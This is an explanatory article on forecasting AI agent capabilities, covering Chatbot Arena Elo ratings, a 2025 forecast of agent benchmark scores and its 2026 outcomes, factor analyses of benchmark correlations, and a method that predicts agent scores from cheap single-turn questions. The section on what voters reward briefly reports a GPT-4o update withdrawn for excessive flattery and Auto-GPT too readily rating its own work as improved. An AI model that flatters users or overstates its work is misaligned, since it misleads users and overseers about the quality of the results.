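To use conversation in a forecast, one needs a number for how good it is. The usual choice is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system first used to rank chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

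$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. In the basic system, the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, and takes more after a surprising result. Chatbot Arena later switched to calculating ratings from all the votes at once, which makes them steadier but keeps the same relation between rating gaps and win rates.

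Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1300 can't be interpreted without knowing which other models were in the pool. The ratings are still attractive to forecasters because nearly every well-known model has one and because they have no ceiling, whereas a benchmark score stops being useful as it nears 100%.

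### From release date to chat rating to agent score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used these ratings to predict how well agents would perform a year later. It is the most direct test so far of whether a model's conversational ability predicts its ability as an autonomous agent.

Their method has two steps. They began by taking the models at the frontier, meaning those with a higher rating than any earlier model, and fitting a straight line from release date $t$ to rating $R$:

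$$R = c\,t + d$$

They then fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, from rating to benchmark score $S$, this time using all the models they had:

$$S = \sigma(kR + m), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. The forecast for January 2026 uses the line to predict the best model's rating at that date, then uses the sigmoid to convert that rating into a predicted score.

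Pimpale and colleagues first tested the method on past data from 38 openly available models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups.

One version of the test predicted each new model's benchmark scores from its actual chat rating. The typical error (the root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.080. Predictions from a general capability factor, a single number that summarizes a model's results on many other benchmarks, had a smaller error of 0.068. The error was 0.102 for predictions from training compute and 0.146 for predictions from release date alone.

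Chat ratings predict much better than release dates here, partly because developers release large and small models at the same time. In September 2024, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other. The larger model scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and the smaller one scored 17%. Their chat ratings, 1259 and 1054, reflected that difference, but their release dates were too close together to do so.

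A forecaster doesn't have next year's chat ratings, however, and mostly cares about the best models rather than all of them. The researchers therefore also tested the complete route, scoring it only on frontier models. These were its errors:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through chat rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
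| Through the general capability factor | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Adding the chat rating cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a quarter, but it increased the error of the compute-based forecast by about two thirds. If chat ratings reliably added information, they probably would not help one forecast so much and hurt the other so much. Few models were at the frontier, so both changes could be mostly noise.

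The test also had little to do with agents. All six benchmarks grade a single response to a question in science, mathematics or logic, or to instructions about how to write an answer. None requires a model to act, see what happens and try again. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, so the test couldn't show how well the method predicts results a year ahead.

### Models with equal ratings and unequal agents

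For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs reported in real software projects, each of which the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Cybench contains hacking challenges. RE-Bench consists of the eight-hour machine-learning research problems that METR also included in its original set, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. METR supplied the RE-Bench scores for eight models. Here are some of the results:

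| Model | Released | Chat rating | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1176 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1268 | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1274 | 8% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 1284 | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1285 | 21% | 12.5% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1306 | 18% | 15% |

GPT-4o and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same chat rating, but Claude repaired about 50% more faults. GPT-4o mini was rated slightly higher than the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the June version repaired more than three times as many faults. Since the sigmoid gives one score for each rating, no choice of $k$ and $m$ could have fitted these pairs.

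These data also allow a rough check on whether chat ratings help predict agent scores beyond the general upward trend. Comparing only the ten rated models released between June and December 2024 removes most of that trend. Across those ten, the correlation between chat rating and SWE-bench Verified score is about 0.76, but it depends heavily on two models. Without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest rating and score, and OpenAI's o1, which had the highest of both, the correlation falls to about 0.38, which could easily be chance with eight models.

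A chat rating can distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but it is a poor guide to which of two strong models is the better agent. It also understates how much agents differ in ability. Based on their ratings, o1 should win about 71% of votes against Llama 3.1 8B, but on SWE-bench Verified, o1 solved 34% of the problems and Llama about 1%.

### What happened by January 2026

The researchers made two forecasts for each benchmark where they could, one for models in a simple scaffold like their own and one for the best public results, which came from scaffolds that people had carefully built for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best one.

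| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 87% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 77% |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 66% | rose faster than human forecasters expected |
| Cybench, simple scaffold | 55% | no comparable result |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | rose more slowly than two well-placed forecasters expected |

The 81% comes from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The 87% forecast was six points too high. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* records uneven progress, with a jump from 55% to 62% in December 2024, then a slower climb to 70% during 2025.

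The simple-scaffold forecast missed by much more, in the other direction. The maintainers of SWE-bench test language models in a minimal program that gives them only a command line. In February 2026, Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 76.8% of the problems this way. Anthropic had released that model in November, so it is fair to compare the result with a forecast for January. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best scaffolds to be 33 points ahead of a simple one, but the lead was only about four points.

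Their forecasts of when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified followed the same pattern. They expected the best results to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an online tracker, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at 93.9%. The forecast was close, although its interval was nearly two years wide. They expected agents with a simple scaffold to reach 90% in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the minimal program by 1 September 2026, so this forecast was at least 16 months too late.

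A change in training probably explains much of this. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had become a major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model tries many tasks and receives a reward whenever an automatic check finds its result correct. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learn to break problems into steps and go back and forth until they find a solution. In 2024, the builders of elaborate scaffolds supplied much of that structure themselves, for example by prompting the model separately to find the fault, write a test and retry. A model that already works this way gains less from such a scaffold.

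Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they made no allowance for the new reasoning models. Their forecast for simple scaffolds was too low, but raising the one for the best scaffolds would have made it less accurate.

The forecasts for the other two benchmarks are harder to score. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than survey participants' combined forecast. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the group's staff who did well in a field of 413, had expected more progress on RE-Bench than occurred. These forecasters' errors are only indirect evidence here, since they may have predicted quite different numbers from 66% and 0.73.

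### Chat ratings or the calendar?

The forecast of 87% was fairly good, but conversation may deserve little of the credit. Nobody used a chat rating from 2026 to make it. Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives

$$S = \sigma(kc\,t + kd + m)$$

which is simply a sigmoid in the release date. Anyone who fitted a curve directly from date to score would have used a formula of exactly the same shape. The chat ratings only affected how steep the curve was and where it sat.

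Chat ratings could still have been useful for forecasting agents. By early 2025 only a few models had ever been at the frontier on agent benchmarks, and a curve fitted to so few points is unreliable. Using chat ratings as an intermediate step let the researchers include the scores of weaker models when fitting the sigmoid, and the line from date to rating could include models that nobody had tested as agents. This is a sensible way to work with scarce data, but any other measure available for most models could serve the same purpose, and the general capability factor did so better in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues chose chat ratings for the agent forecasts partly because they were easier to get.

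Comparing these forecasts with others made from dates alone would show how much the ratings helped, but the researchers published that comparison for the six question-and-answer benchmarks and not for the agent ones. Human forecasts are a rough substitute. According to Epoch AI, the median human prediction for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%. Some forecasters reasoned that the tasks suited reasoning models, or that developers were training specifically to do well on them. The chat-based method gave 87%, so it did about as well as people thinking about agents directly.

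The forecast missed by a wide margin either because the best chat ratings rose much faster than the line predicted or because agents became much better at any given rating. In the first case, conversation and autonomy might still have been improving together, and the forecast would have been wrong only about timing. The second would mean that the link between them had weakened. Determining which happened would require putting the old and new models' ratings on one scale. The change in training makes the second explanation more likely, because rewarding a model for passing software tests can make it much better at repairing software without making its conversation much more pleasant.

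### What voters reward

Chat ratings measure which answers people prefer, and some of those preferences have nothing to do with ability. Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to favor longer answers and ones with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024 the site's operators began to publish ratings that adjust for this by adding terms for length and formatting to the formula that predicts each vote, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that its style can explain. GPT-4o mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. That brought the ranking closer to the results on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o mini did much worse than its original rating suggested, so style had apparently hidden part of the difference between the two models.

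Flattery can also win votes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, who had seemed to like the new version in tests before the release. Agreeableness is a serious fault in an agent, because a model that praises bad code will not go back and fix it. Auto-GPT, for example, already too readily rated its tutorial as improved.

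Developers can also target the ratings directly. That same month, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. A developer can also test several private versions and publish only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, which is nearly as much as the gain between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

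This would damage a forecast only if it affected some models more than others, since forecasts depend on the differences between ratings. That could happen if some developers pursued votes harder than others, or if all of them pursued votes harder each year. The newest models' ratings would then exaggerate their improvement over older models, and a forecaster using a curve fitted to the older models would expect too much from the new agents.

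Voters also find it harder to judge which model is more capable as models improve, because when both answer an everyday question correctly, there is little except style to choose between them. A voter who reads a piece of code for a minute probably won't notice that it fails on unusual inputs, but a hidden test will expose the failure.

The best chatbot and the best coding agent were still different models in late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Chatbot Arena's text ranking that November and scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days later with a lower chat rating but scored 80.9%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

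SWE-bench Verified can no longer show whether chat and agent rankings agree for the models of late 2026. Vals AI's September results put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. First and third place differ by four problems out of 500, a gap that chance alone could reverse. A useful comparison would need tasks long enough to separate these models, such as METR's newest ones, and perhaps twenty models released within a few months of each other. It would also need chat ratings adjusted for style, because otherwise a disagreement might only reflect voters' preference for formatting such as bullet points.

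## Whether benchmark scores share one underlying ability

Pimpale and colleagues tested their forecasts on past data and found that a single number summarizing a model's results on many benchmarks predicted its other scores better than its chat rating did. One general ability may determine most of what models can do. If so, unusually fast progress in mathematics or video understanding would be evidence about agents, because all three would depend on that ability. Researchers look for it by collecting many models' scores and checking how similarly different benchmarks rank the models.

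### Rank correlation and principal components

Suppose five models take three benchmarks, with these invented results:

| Model | Mathematics | Agent tasks | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% (1st) | 60% (1st) | 74% (2nd) |
| B | 85% (2nd) | 41% (3rd) | 80% (1st) |
| C | 70% (3rd) | 52% (2nd) | 58% (4th) |
| D | 55% (4th) | 15% (5th) | 66% (3rd) |
| E | 40% (5th) | 24% (4th) | 50% (5th) |

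A rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only the two orderings. If $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For mathematics and agent tasks, four of the models' ranks differ by one place, so $\sum d^2$ is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Mathematics and video questions also correlate at 0.8. For agent tasks and video questions, however, $\sum d^2$ is 14 and the correlation is only 0.3.

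Principal component analysis uses all the columns at once. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Applied to the ranks in the table, the first component captures 76% of the variance. Its weights are 0.66 for mathematics and 0.53 for each of the other two columns, so it measures how good a model is overall. The second component captures 23%. Its weights are 0 for mathematics and 0.71 and −0.71 for the other two, so it measures whether a model is better at agent tasks or at video questions.

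Models that are good at agent tasks also tend to be good at video questions here, even though the two have opposite signs on the second component. When the first component has only positive weights, every later component must have both positive and negative weights to be orthogonal to it, so the minus sign alone doesn't show a trade-off between the two abilities.

The share of variance that the first component explains can mislead too, because it mostly restates the average correlation between benchmarks. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, that share is $(1+(K-1)r)/K$, which is 75% for 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73. Finding that benchmarks correlate at about 0.7 is therefore nearly the same as finding that one factor explains three quarters of the variance.

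### Epoch AI's matrix

Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks (15 elsewhere in its write-up) and calculated the rank correlation for each pair with at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

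None of the four categories covers agents, so the 0.68 figure doesn't measure how closely other abilities track autonomy. Correlations for individual pairs are also weak evidence when the pairs share so few models. With five models, two rankings must agree perfectly for their correlation to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate more. Its data on METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others. Epoch also names time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as benchmarks on which current models differ despite the high correlations.

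### Removing the common trend

Some researchers have tried to remove this common trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a straight line to scores by release date on each of five benchmarks, then analyzes how far each of 19 models is above or below the lines. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts a public leaderboard from July 2026 in a similar way, using 96 models and settings with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require agents to use tools. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) removes the effect of model size instead.

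| Analysis | Benchmarks | Effect removed | Measure of agreement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5, none for agents | release date | variance captured by first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 12, including 4 for professional or agent work | release date | first factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | parts of one reasoning benchmark | model size | average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

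Benchmark scores agree less after the adjustment in each analysis, but they still agree a good deal. In Krakauer's data, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlate positively, so a model that does better than expected for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others. Zhu's estimate of the fall in agreement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

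Zhu's data come closest to testing whether this holds for agents. Release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation in the four work benchmarks, while a simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%. That average included the remaining work benchmarks, so some of the increase may come from using one agent test to predict another.

Adjusting for release date also doesn't remove the effect of model size, since companies often release large and small models together. Forecasters mostly care about the largest and best models, which vary less in size, so general ability may explain less of the difference between their scores.

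### One scale for 41 benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the agreement among benchmarks to compare models that were never tested on the same one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into what it describes as a single "general capability" scale. An individual benchmark can distinguish two models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for both, and models now improve so fast that most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years.

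The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$S_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. Models that took both an old test and a new one connect the difficulties of the two, and so connect all the other models that took only one of them.

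As with chat ratings, only differences in capability matter, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One version of GPT-5 mini, rated 142, scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, these scores would imply difficulties of about 129 for the practice AIME and 156 for FrontierMath. A model at 150 should then score about 89% and 34%, respectively.

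Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Its estimates of model capability also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that ratio, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. But similar growth rates alone don't show that the index and the time horizon are linked.

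### The "Claudiness" component

Differences between a model's actual scores and those the index predicts can show where the model specializes. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software faults, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

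Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the same kind of data. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each model's missing scores from the five models most similar to it. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, for example 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

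The second component had these main weights:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operate a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
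| VPCT | predict simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The author first thought the component described models that were good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

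If we take the result at face value, video understanding and agentic ability are partly separate skills. Among models with the same general ability, those better at video questions would tend to be slightly worse agents. That would count against using a jump in video understanding to predict a jump in autonomy. The result also fits Anthropic's record of building leading agents without an image generator.

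The evidence is weak, though. Epoch compared the components with those from random tables of the same shape, and the second component was barely larger than chance would produce. That component also had to give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative weights, so the only informative part is which benchmarks fell on each side. Filling in missing scores from similar models may have exaggerated the pattern, because one Claude model's missing score could easily be based on the scores of other Claude models.

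The component is also a poor measure of either vision or autonomy. Agents usually operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so OSWorld and OSUniverse require vision as well as autonomy. GPT-5 was among the five least Claude-like models, even though at its release in August 2025 it had the longest time horizon METR had measured.

A larger analysis found a similar division between companies but a different one between benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23% of the possible pairs. Its predictions of hidden scores were most accurate when each model was described by two numbers. Claude models took four of the top five places on the second number, which separated coding and long-document benchmarks from competition mathematics and web-search agent benchmarks. Mathematics was therefore on the same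 side as some agent tasks, whereas Epoch's analysis had them on opposite sides. Companies seem to have their own profiles, but there is much weaker evidence for a general trade-off between agent ability and vision or mathematics.

### One factor, three or four

Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but tries to separate what benchmarks share from each one's noise and peculiarities. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later studied 591 models and found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance.

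These results conflict less than they seem to. According to Kearns, the comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so even the three separate factors have something in common. Ilić and Gignac's statistical model also had a second, narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues' statistical model fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, which they attribute to having only 29 language models in the sample.

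The number may also change as companies change how they build models. Krakauer analyzed four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding separately in four periods:

| Models released | Number of models | Variance captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

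Krakauer's explanation is that companies first improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, which improved all abilities together. They then began to specialize in skills such as long reasoning and tool use. If that is right, chat or mathematics scores were better evidence about other abilities in 2023 than they are now.

But four models are too few to establish the final drop, and no second component was statistically significant in any period with enough models to test. The drop could also have occurred because the best models were close to the maximum score on some of these old benchmarks by late 2024. When all the models score about 95%, small errors determine their ranking, and correlations fall even if no model has specialized.

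Larger samples from 2026 still show a strong common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the first component explains 79% of the variance before the adjustment for dates. Both samples mix models of different ages, which raises these percentages, so they don't rule out the decline Krakauer reports among models of the same age.

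The general factor looks weaker among agent benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) compares 55 models on programming, research, office workflows, graphical interfaces and calls to software functions. The first component captures 54.8% of the variance, and three components are needed to reach 80%. If every pair of groups correlated equally, the correlation would be about 0.44. Noise may be lowering the correlations, since a model needed only 30 results in a group to qualify. Even so, a model that repairs software well may not be equally good at operating a website, so "progress in agents" can refer to several different things.

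Scores also vary with the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that when eight models used the same scaffold, one component captured 73.7% of the variance in their scores. When the analysis also included models in their developers' own scaffolds, the first component's share fell and a second appeared that reflected the choice of scaffold. Benchmarks that test a model without a scaffold can't measure that second component.

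The evidence for a separate agent ability depends on the method. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found no separate factor for the four work benchmarks under the rule fixed in advance. The four benchmarks did group together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but the estimates were imprecise.

A four-axis version of the Epoch index, fitted in August 2026, gives agents their own axis, alongside axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, and older question-and-answer tests. A single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions, because most people solve the puzzles easily and fail the science questions, while many models do the reverse. The four-axis version also predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does.

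Its axes depend partly on assumptions, though. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the statistical model included extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new versions of an AI model usually improve. Even then, four of the ten fits placed human groups and some older or small AI models differently on the agent axis.

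### What a factor can't detect

All these methods find only abilities on which the models in the sample differ, because an ability that every model has, or every model lacks, produces no variation for a factor to represent. The ADeLe Team argue that this limitation explains why Burnell, Ilić and Epoch got different answers. The team are promoting a rival method that scores each task on 18 abilities chosen in advance.

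This is a serious problem for predicting autonomy. In early 2023 hardly any model could keep working through a day-long task and recover from its own mistakes, so nearly every model would have scored zero on a benchmark of that ability. The benchmark would have correlated with nothing, and an analyst might well have left it out. The general factor could then have captured almost all the variation in the remaining benchmarks without predicting when long tasks would become possible.

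The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch's analysis of Claudiness relied heavily on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, so its first component reflected those abilities. Adding data to the index can also change the scores of models whose own results stayed the same. In July 2026, Epoch added 13 benchmarks to its collection and used seven of the latest additions in the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *BenchScope* (2026), a study of what separates models within and across benchmarks, found that only the first two components were reproducible across different sets of models.

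Benchmarks do not always share a strong common factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on benchmarks of how safely agents behave, such as whether they refuse harmful tasks. The median correlation is only 0.22, and an analysis of ranks finds no common factor. So the agreement among ordinary benchmarks does reflect something about the models, even if its size depends on who chose the tests.

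### Deep ability or many separate efforts

Epoch's Claudiness analysis offers two explanations for that agreement. In the world it calls "deep", one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability gets better results on all of them. Early language models fit this description, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks.

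In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers have the resources to work on everything at once. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else, is an extreme example of how separate abilities can be.

Benchmark scores may rise together because they share one underlying ability, or only because developers are funding every area at once. The scores would look similar either way until investment shifted. Suppose a developer moves most of its video budget to agents. If there is a common ability, the work on agents raises it, so the developer's video scores keep rising too. If the scores rose together only because of funding, agents improve faster while video stalls. A general cut in spending would slow progress in both cases, but without a common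 ability, the areas that lost the most funding would fall behind and the correlations between benchmarks would weaken.

Whether the correlation between benchmark scores is deep or contingent matters more to forecasters than the exact number of factors. If it is deep, surprisingly good results in mathematics or video are a reason to expect better agents. If it is contingent, those results may only show what a company decided to work on, and its spending on agent training would be a better signal of progress in agents.

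Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch finds stronger evidence in developers' large investments in specialized training data, since one general ability would give them less reason to buy practice environments for particular industries. But developers might buy those environments because practice in one industry helps in others.

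Some models also appear specialized only because they have had more practice for some tests than for others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two collections of mathematics questions. The rankings differed at first but became much more alike after every model had the same kind of practice on each benchmark. This is evidence of a common ability, at least within mathematics, but the two collections are too similar to show that mathematics and autonomy share one.

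Epoch suggests testing the deep explanation with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, developers' separate efforts would not easily explain why. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make the contingent explanation look stronger than it is.

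A broader version of the training experiment suggested for image generation would avoid most of these problems. A developer could train one copy of a model only on agent tasks, another only on mathematics and a third only on video, then test each copy on all three. If the deep explanation is right, each copy should also improve on the tasks it wasn't trained on.

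## Single-turn tests as predictors of agent scores

If one underlying ability explains most of the differences between models, developers should be able to predict how good an agent will be from single-turn tests, which involve no acting. The model answers each question once, and a program checks the answer. These tests are far cheaper than agent tests. At the prices *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, or $1.19 per task, while most single-turn questions cost less than two cents each.

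### Observational scaling laws

Researchers who want a scaling law normally have to train the same kind of model at many sizes, as Henighan and colleagues did. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power, so a single curve from computing power to scores would not fit all these models. Ruan and colleagues therefore put a measure of ability in between:

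$$z = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad S = \sigma(\beta \cdot z + \alpha)$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used for training, and $z$ is a short list of numbers that describe a model's abilities, taken from the principal components of its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Each model family $f$, such as Meta's Llama models, has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which determine how efficiently it turns computing power into ability. The S-shaped curve relating ability to the score $S$ is the same for every family.

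If you already have a model's benchmark scores, you can predict its performance as an agent using only the equation for $S$. Ruan and colleagues report that simpler benchmarks precisely predicted the agent performance of models such as GPT-4. The chat-rating forecast has the same form, with a rating in place of $z$.

A pool of 100 public models includes many weak ones, though, so a curve fitted to it may, like chat ratings, be little help in choosing between two strong models.

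### How PACE picks its questions

Song and colleagues tried the harder comparison in July 2026. They compared 14 strong models released between about July 2025 and February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Because the releases were so close together, the common trend can explain only a small part of the differences between the models.

The agent scores came from a public index in which every model runs in the same scaffold. They covered GAIA and three software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. The bug reports in SWE-bench Multimodal include screenshots or diagrams, and in SWT-Bench the agent has to write a test that exposes a bug. For the cheap tests, Song and colleagues ran 19 single-turn benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code, planning, image understanding and other skills, with nearly 60,000 questions in total.

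PACE then looks for the 100 questions that best predict each agent benchmark. For every question $i$ it calculates $|\rho_i|$, the strength of the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their agent scores. It also calculates a leverage $h_i$, which is high when the question contributes a lot to the main patterns in which models get which questions right. One list takes the questions with the highest $|\rho_i|$, and another takes those with the highest $h_i \times |\rho_i|$. A linear regression on each list predicts the agent score, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two:

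$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_{\text{local}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\text{global}}$$

An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score is partly luck. To avoid fitting the regression to this noise, PACE repeatedly samples the agent tasks at random and fits the regression to the scores from all the samples.

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent ranking by accident. Across 13 models, about one in a thousand questions unrelated to agents would still reach a rank correlation of 0.8 in one direction or the other, so a pool of 60,000 would produce dozens by chance. To guard against this, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the omitted model's score.

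| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Correct choice between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

A random sample of the real agent tasks predicts agent scores as well as PACE's questions only if the sample costs about 100 times as much to run.

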